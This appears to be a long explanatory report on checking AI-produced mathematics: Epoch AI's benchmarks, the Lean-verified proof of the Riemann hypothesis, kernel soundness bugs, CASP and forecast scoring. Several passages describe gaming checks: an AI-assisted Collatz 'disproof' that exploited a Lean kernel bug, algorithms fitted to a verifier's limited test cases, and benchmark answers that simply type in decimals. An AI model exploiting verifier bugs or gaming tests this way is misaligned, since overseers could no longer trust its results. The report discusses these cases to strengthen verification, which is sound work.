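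More significant results followed in the summer. David Turturean, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a number theory problem rated "solid result". In August six mathematicians published the polynomial for M23. *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, recounts that researchers found polynomials for 25 of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic between 1984 and 1989, leaving only M23. According to the abstract of a talk by one of the six, *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (University of Pittsburgh), the project began at a workshop on AI and number theory in May 2026, and AI tools played a role in it.

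A program can confirm the polynomial's symmetry, but it can't determine whether a human or an AI came up with the idea. Epoch AI at first recorded M23 as solved by humans, because its rule for crediting AI required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI. Epoch AI had to rely on what the mathematicians wrote, and one of them thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning.

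A day later Epoch AI recorded another problem as solved by AI, this time provisionally. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest size for which nobody had found one, according to *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced one on X, along with matrices for all the other missing sizes up to 2000, and credited two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that this new "one-tweet mathematics" annoyed some colleagues. The 668 matrix is still easy to check, because a program only has to confirm that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in 334 places.

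In September Epoch AI introduced a third label for such cases, "human + AI", and relabelled several problems. It covers problems that AI did not solve alone but that people would probably not have solved without it. When an analysis allows only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions. Comparing totals from before and after the change therefore requires checking the labels first.

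### When the verifier is wrong

In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces with many singularities, or sharp points. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that passing the string through itself once can untie it. Epoch AI had used this pilot problem to illustrate the "breakthrough" level.

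Yes-or-no algorithms are hard to test. If the algorithm answers yes for a knot, it can show where to make the change, and the verifier can try it, but a no by itself gives the verifier nothing to check. The verifier can test the algorithm on knots for which mathematicians already know the answer is no, but an algorithm that only applies known methods might pass.

Outsiders can't easily look for such faults, because Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Buyers have to report any success to Epoch AI and the contributor, but they don't have to report failures. The secrecy hardly matters for M23 or the Hadamard matrix, since any competent programmer could write another check. It matters more when the verifier tests an algorithm on a limited set of cases, because a developer who can run the verifier repeatedly could end up fitting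 an algorithm to those cases.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't suit a verifier that tests objects. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a second benchmark for such problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom chose the open ones he thought most interesting and most difficult. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, written in the language of Lean, software that can check a proof step by step. An AI system has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture can still be used, though in rare cases neither might be provable.

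Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. The fixed list is a response to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI's results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." When a company announces that it has solved five problems, the announcement may not show how many it tried.

In the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). Four other models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the five conjectures it solved.

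| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successes on problems 74 and 126 look dependable. If Astra's chance on problem 548 is about one in three, a single benchmark attempt would fail about two times in three, even with enough money. Cost matters too. During the official run, Epoch AI's software underpriced Astra's spending, which let Astra spend enough to disprove problem 1. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result because the true cost was $405. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

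Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The resulting 25% is not comparable to Astra's 3%, because it combines the work of different systems and people under different budgets.

The scores may also understate how much mathematics the systems can do, because a system must both find an argument and write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on points at unit distance from one another, took up 18 pages of ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A $300 budget could run out long before such a translation was finished.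 Epoch AI had avoided Lean for Open Problems partly for this reason.

### Scores without a ceiling

A few of the Open Problems require an improvement on an existing record. Epoch AI counts such a problem as solved once the record is broken, because nobody has put comparable effort into beating the new one. On optimisation benchmarks, by contrast, scores can keep rising. Epoch AI gives the example of PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems carry out post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The human score is 51.1%, and Epoch AI sees no reason why AI systems can't exceed it. ALE-bench measures how well AI systems write programs that find good solutions under many constraints, and AlgoTune measures how much they can speed up numerical programs.

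Every system attempts the same tasks in these tests, so they provide the comparable score that Open Problems lacks. But nobody knows the best possible result on each task. A numerical program can only be made so fast, so when systems stop speeding it up, they may have reached the limit of their ability, or the program may already be as fast as possible. The size of a gain is also hard to interpret, since the last 2% of improvement before an unknown limit could take more skill than the first 50%.

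The measurement can also mislead, because a program that a system has sped up on the test inputs might be no faster on others. As with the algorithms in Open Problems, the designer has to choose test cases that a shortcut would not cover.

### Whether checkable problems are a fair sample

The main objection to Open Problems is that its problems are not typical of mathematics. Each must ask for something a program can test, which favours combinatorics and number theory and leaves out the slow development of new theory. AI systems may be especially good at this kind of problem, in which case solving many of them quickly would be little evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics.

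Epoch AI raised this objection itself, in a list of five caveats published before any of the problems had been solved. The other four concern individual solutions: people may have done the conceptual work, an overlooked paper may already have contained most of the answer, massive computing may have replaced insight, or the verifier may have accepted something it shouldn't have. Investigators can look into these case by case. The caveat about computing would have applied to RSA-896, and the one about people's conceptual work to M23. HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, illustrates the problem with verifiers. It accepts an exact formula if the formula's value matches a known number to many decimal places, so a system could just type in the decimals. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the benchmark's makers use a language model to catch such answers.

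This method can't reveal bias in the sample. Even if every solution on the list were wholly original and produced by AI alone, the systems might still fail at every problem that was ineligible for the list. Evidence about this bias has to come from other kinds of problems.

FrontierMath Erdős includes solutions that a program could not check by testing an object. Three of Astra's five solutions are proofs of general statements, and one of the disproofs, for Problem 1, also gives no object to test. Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, though the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of $n$ such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that no fraction works, however small, but its proof does not indicate how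 large $n$ must be before a given fraction fails, so it provides no set for a program to check. A system that could only find checkable objects would not have produced this result.

The Erdős list has its own biases. One person chose it, seven of the 68 conjectures are about a single kind of number set, and every statement had to be expressible using definitions already in Lean's library or short additions to them. Another limitation, which it shares with Open Problems, is that someone else has already found each question and made it precise. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, a member of the Open Problems editorial board, as saying he finds it harder in research to discover the right statements than to prove them. In July 2026, the overview page of Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) stated that even AI's most impressive results in mathematics had so far applied known techniques.

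The objection therefore refutes the broad claim that a good record on these benchmarks shows general mathematical ability. It does not refute the narrower claim that AI systems can now solve some precisely stated problems that capable mathematicians had failed to solve, including some whose solutions are not objects a program can test.

### What a failure shows

When a system fails on one of the Open Problems, the system may be too weak or the problem may have no solution, and the result looks the same either way. A single failure is therefore weak evidence. Many failures at the same level of significance are much stronger. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is solvable and $s$ the chance that a certain system solves it if it is. If the problems are independent, the chance that the system fails all of $k$ problems is

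$$(1-qs)^k$$

Suppose that 80% of the problems are solvable and the system would solve half of those. It then has a 60% chance of failing any one problem, but only a 0.6% chance of failing ten in a row. Even if only 60% of the problems are solvable, the chance of ten straight failures is below 3%. An observer who sees ten straight failures can fairly conclude that the system is weaker than supposed, at least with the time and money it had. The chance of ten failures is higher than calculated here if the doubts about solvability are connected, for instance because the same mistaken belief lies behind several of the problems.

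Epoch AI tries to limit the number of hopeless tasks. It leaves out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, and in September it removed a problem after losing confidence that any counterexample would be small enough for the verifier. But experts can be wrong about whether a counterexample exists. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that in July Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample only 216 characters long to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood since 1939.

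Erdős problem 74, by contrast, had a negative answer. It concerns colouring infinite networks so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some networks need infinitely many colours even though every finite part needs only two after a few links are removed. Astra proved that if the number of links that may be removed grows slowly enough with the size of the part, three colours are always enough for the whole network, so no such network exists. If the task had been to build one, every system would have failed, and no number of failed attempts would have shown that the task was impossible.

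## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof too long for anyone to read

The Riemann hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many numbers, so showing that it is true takes a proof, rather than a single object that a program can test, such as a Hadamard matrix. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI model Claude produced a proof in November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of code, and no mathematician has read it. Mathematicians accept it because several programs checked the proof and people checked that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

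### The hypothesis and the release

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum equals the product over primes because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1, where it has no value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the "trivial" zeros) and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

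Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the distribution of the primes, and zeros further to the right add larger ripples. If they are all on the line, the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but a single exception further out would have refuted it.

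On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts, but no paper. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. In the note, Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Checking the proof can't confirm his account of how it was found, just as multiplying two primes couldn't confirm what Claude had done for RSA-896. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Readers therefore had good reason to want a check that didn't depend on the company's word.

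### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which also checks solutions to the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, is a type of software called a proof assistant. The author starts with a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. The statement can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The author then writes the proof, often as instructions such as "simplify both sides" or "treat even and odd numbers separately". Lean's front end expands these into a proof term, which records every step of the argument.

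The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether each step is valid. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "date" or "sum of money" in an ordinary program, and a proof as an item of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Using it requires supplying a proof of A, and the kernel checks that the supplied item has type A. If the item proves something slightly different, the kernel rejects the step, much as a payroll program rejects a date where it needs a sum of money.

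Reasoning in Lean starts from its built-in rules and three standard axioms. One axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets an author who chooses to ignore the difference between two objects treat them as equal, as clock arithmetic does with 2 and 14. An author can also add axioms, or write "sorry" to leave a gap, but either will appear when Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem.

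Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate, because only the checker has to be trustworthy, not the search for the proof. AI systems can therefore write formal proofs on a scale people never attempted. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took around 20 years of human work and filled 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and AI wrote it in 11 days.

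### Reading the statement

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena Project, 2026). The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind. A person has to answer this, because a program can compare a formal statement only with other formal statements.

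Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. He writes this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $a=b=c=0$ satisfies the equation.

Nobody could prove that version, so anyone who tried would probably discover the mistake. Accidentally making a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had allowed only exponents divisible by 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat knew how to prove it. The kernel would accept that proof as readily as a proof of the whole theorem.

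Such mismatches are common. Of the roughly 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website that used Buzzard's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

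Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if }\ \zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\ldots\quad\text{and}\quad s\neq 1,\quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The first exception removes the trivial zeros. The second excludes the point 1, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how it was added. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has an accidental value at 1, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the accidental value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Because the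 value isn't 0, the exception doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

Experts had therefore examined this line closely before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. They also used the surrounding theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a proof that would probably have failed if the basic definitions had been wrong.

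Alpöge's archive proves four further theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. These statements were new, so they needed more care. They cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0 or ½, and two of the statements would be false if "greater than 0" were changed to "at least 0". But all the statements together take only about twenty lines.

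Readers who don't trust Mathlib's zeta function can look at a consequence that doesn't mention it. Maier reports that someone combined the proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. It says that for every whole number $n$ above 5040, the sum $\sigma(n)$ of its divisors satisfies

$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\,\ln\ln n$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Those of 5040 add up to 19,344, slightly above their limit of about 19,237, which is why the inequality starts after 5040. The statement needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant, so it contains much less that could be wrong.

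### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error. This can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs such code in a sandbox, isolated from his other files, because AI-generated code could in theory delete them.

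The mathematician Andrew Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and he published the logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people had compiled the code by the next day, and they all obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

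The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. A dishonest or confused author could define something called "RiemannHypothesis" that means 1 = 1, or alter a definition in the library the proof uses. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. A program called Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge. In Lean's example, Comparator permits only the three standard axioms.

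Comparator and a second program both confirmed the match. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that all five theorems depended only on the standard axioms. A reader who accepts these results can ignore nearly all of the archive. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only prove it.

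### What the independent checkers found

Buzzard's last question is whether checkers other than Lean's own kernel accept the proof. Lean can export a proof as plain data, about 62 gigabytes in this case, and a separately written program can then check it without running any of the author's code. Sutherland ran several such programs on the day of the release, and the table gives their results as of 22:05 UTC. A thread is one of the tasks a computer runs in parallel.

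| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | exported proof | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | exported proof | declined to check it |
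| Lean's own kernel, two builds | exported proof | still running |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof, not because they had found an error. Another program, lean4lean, stopped at a step limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel was slow on the export because it uses only one thread.

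The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof, which con-ron had also accepted by then. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but the following morning Maier described that run and the last stages of Comparator as unfinished. The discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and no checker had rejected anything. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he repeated the main checks on his university's computers and got the same result.

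A much shorter proof soon made a complete run practical. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it for five hours, and all six kernels accepted it. Its statements are identical to the original's, but it uses a different release of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland compared the two releases and found that some lower-level definitions differ, but had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

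Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run their checks. The verdicts came from the checkers, which Claude only helped to operate. It would be a serious weakness if Claude had judged its own proof. Anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the work. According to Sutherland's instructions, the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on 64 threads.

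### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof, but it exploited a bug and was not a valid proof.

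Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define a data type that refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. While processing certain definitions like this, the kernel lost part of an expression before checking it. An invalid expression in that part could go unchecked and lead to a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's files to a small example and reported the bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour later.

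nanoda did check the part that the kernel missed, but the week-old copy that passed the disproof had a bug of its own somewhere else. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the kernel's came to light, and the disproof happened to get past both. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its code is a translation of the kernel's. Adding another checker therefore gives little protection against a mistake if its author has copied the relevant part.

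Paulson (2026), who works on a rival proof assistant, criticised the whole approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Paulson knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a false proof that had passed the kernel, but soon afterwards, by 1 August, an AI system at OpenAI had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, while some older systems derive them from a few simple principles outside the kernel. Deriving them takes a great deal of work, but it leaves less code in which a mistake could make the system accept a false theorem.

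The Collatz disproof worked by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end's checks. The bug matters to the Riemann proof because, as Maier notes, some of Alpöge's code skips those checks too. This is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The archive's size offers no protection, since one false lemma among 819,000 could invalidate the proof. However, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

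### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded to the summer's bugs by making con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), another post by de Moura.

The proof uses sets to interpret everything con-leche accepts. Each type becomes a set, and a proof of a statement becomes a member of that statement's set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set, which has no members. If everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation, con-leche can never accept a proof of 0 = 1. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and it also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be unsound even without such mistakes.

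The guarantee assumes, among other things, that set theory remains consistent when we add the principle that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" sizes of infinite set. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended set theory. A contradiction in that theory would cast doubt on far more than the Riemann hypothesis.

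Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could also contain mistakes. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to contain exactly the same mistakes.

There is also a circularity, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let that proof through even if it was false. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass, con-leche would also need to contain a real mistake that the Riemann proof relied on, and nanoda and the official kernel would have to accept the same false step. Maier quotes Sutherland's estimate, which seems fair, that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

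### Statements that take thousands of lines

None of these checkers can help if the formal statement is wrong. People could read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the definitions it uses. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because a formal proof already exists. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including the 26 sporadic groups, one of which is M23. In October the company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the theorem in Lean. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of these contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions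 of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

That argument works for some mistakes. If the definition of M23 described another group, the real M23 would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound checker would reject any attempt to prove it. But if a mistake made one entry so broad that it covered many groups it shouldn't, the theorem would become easier to prove, and the proof would still succeed. Someone has to look for that kind of error in the definitions. It would help to prove familiar facts from them, such as that the group called M23 has the right number of elements.

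### A theorem that nobody can yet explain

Mathematicians usually come to believe a proof by following it, which also shows them why the theorem is true. They believe the Riemann proof without understanding why the theorem is true. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press. Martin Bridson, president of the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, expected the road to real understanding to be "long and difficult". According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument in the days after the release.

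Alpöge first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called this a joke, and the true figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which is still too many for anyone to read.

The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map was also too long to check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer go through them, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. A fully formal proof followed in 2005. But people understood the reduction, and the computer only did the repetitive part. In the Riemann proof, the part that people haven't mastered contains the most important new ideas.

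*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to $x$ stays below roughly $\sqrt{x}$. This bound only has to hold throughout some stretch from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, with $Y$ as large as one likes. In the second stage, a zero to the right of the line would push the sum above the bound somewhere in such a stretch, so there can be no zeros on the right. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs every zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

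Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage, which adapts a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the hypothesis. His method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition, so the proof imitates it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum of length $X$, or about a thousand for a sum of length one million.

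Rubinstein began writing an explanation with the help of several AI models, and the draft had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the bound on the prime sum, but it reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Each is a smaller claim that a specialist can study separately.

Anyone who writes such an explanation has to make sure it matches the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the prose and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that they did not correspond. Lean checks only the argument in the code. If a prose account departs from that argument, the theorem is still true, but the account may contain a mistake that no program has checked for.

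On 2 December, Holtz published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), a short derivation that builds on Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's draft. It covers the step from the prime sum to the zeros and restates the remaining estimate in a simpler form. Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that completes this estimate, so for now the only complete proof of the estimate is in Lean.

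## Tests scored by later events or by contradictions: protein structures, forecasts and chess

A program can check a Lean proof or the factors of a number as soon as someone produces them. It can't check a predicted protein structure or an election forecast this way, because the prediction alone doesn't show whether it is right. Testers can wait and compare the prediction with a later measurement or event. They can also look for contradictions between predictions, which reveal mistakes without the wait.

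### How CASP hides the answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does or to design a drug that binds to it. Determining the shape in a laboratory, with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take months or years, while the sequence of amino acids is much easier to obtain. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well people and programs can work out the shape from the sequence.

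CASP relies on blind prediction, in which entrants record their predictions before anyone taking part or scoring knows the outcome. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories tell the organisers about structures they haven't yet released. The organisers publish only the sequences, entrants submit predicted structures, and independent assessors score these blindly against the laboratories' results. For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organisers asked for structures that laboratories expected to make public before September, and planned to release the last targets by the end of July (CASP, 2026). Assessors could not enter the parts of the contest they judged.

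The 2024 round, CASP16, had 101 targets from 56 laboratory groups. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, count more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups. No assessor could have worked out those structures from the sequences alone, and none had to. An assessor has two sets of positions, one predicted and one measured, and a program can calculate how far apart they are. For single proteins, CASP's usual score is

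$$\frac{p_1+p_2+p_4+p_8}{4}$$

where $p_1$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured one, $p_2$ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If a prediction places 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4, it scores 90 out of 100.

The secrecy also rules out memorised answers. Outsiders still have to trust the laboratories to keep their results private and to measure the structures properly.

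### What AlphaFold 2 achieved, and what is still hard

In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures. The best predictions for that year's targets had a median score above 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 was available by then.

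This part of the contest is now saturated. Measured structures contain small errors, so even a perfect prediction would not match them exactly, and most predictions probably agree with the measurements about as closely as those errors allow. When a prediction and a measurement differ, assessors can go back to the raw data. In 2024 one assessor compared predicted and measured structures with the original electron microscope maps and could suggest improvements to the measured structures for three targets. The people who repaired Humanity's Last Exam often had no such data and had to rely on the question writer's word.

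For much of CASP's history, groups that let people adjust the predictions did better than fully automatic servers, but in 2024 a server had the best results for single proteins.

Other structures are harder to predict. Many proteins work in complexes of several chains, and in 2024 the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of these complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Complexes of an antibody with its target were especially difficult. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, almost all predictions were poor unless researchers already knew a similar structure, and AI methods did no better than older ones.

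The organisers therefore concentrated the 2026 round on these weaknesses. They announced the results at a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) credit a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with several first places, including in single proteins and in immune complexes, the category that covers antibodies. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the structures they generate. The report relies on the supercomputer centre's own account and gives ranks without accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell whether the team predicted immune complexes well or only better than the other teams did.

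### Scoring a probability

Forecasts about politics or the economy also suit blind prediction, because the event itself supplies the answer. But a forecaster usually gives a probability, and a single outcome can't show whether 80% was the right one. The Brier score deals with this by averaging over many forecasts. For each one, it is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

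Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance and says so can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% or 60% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

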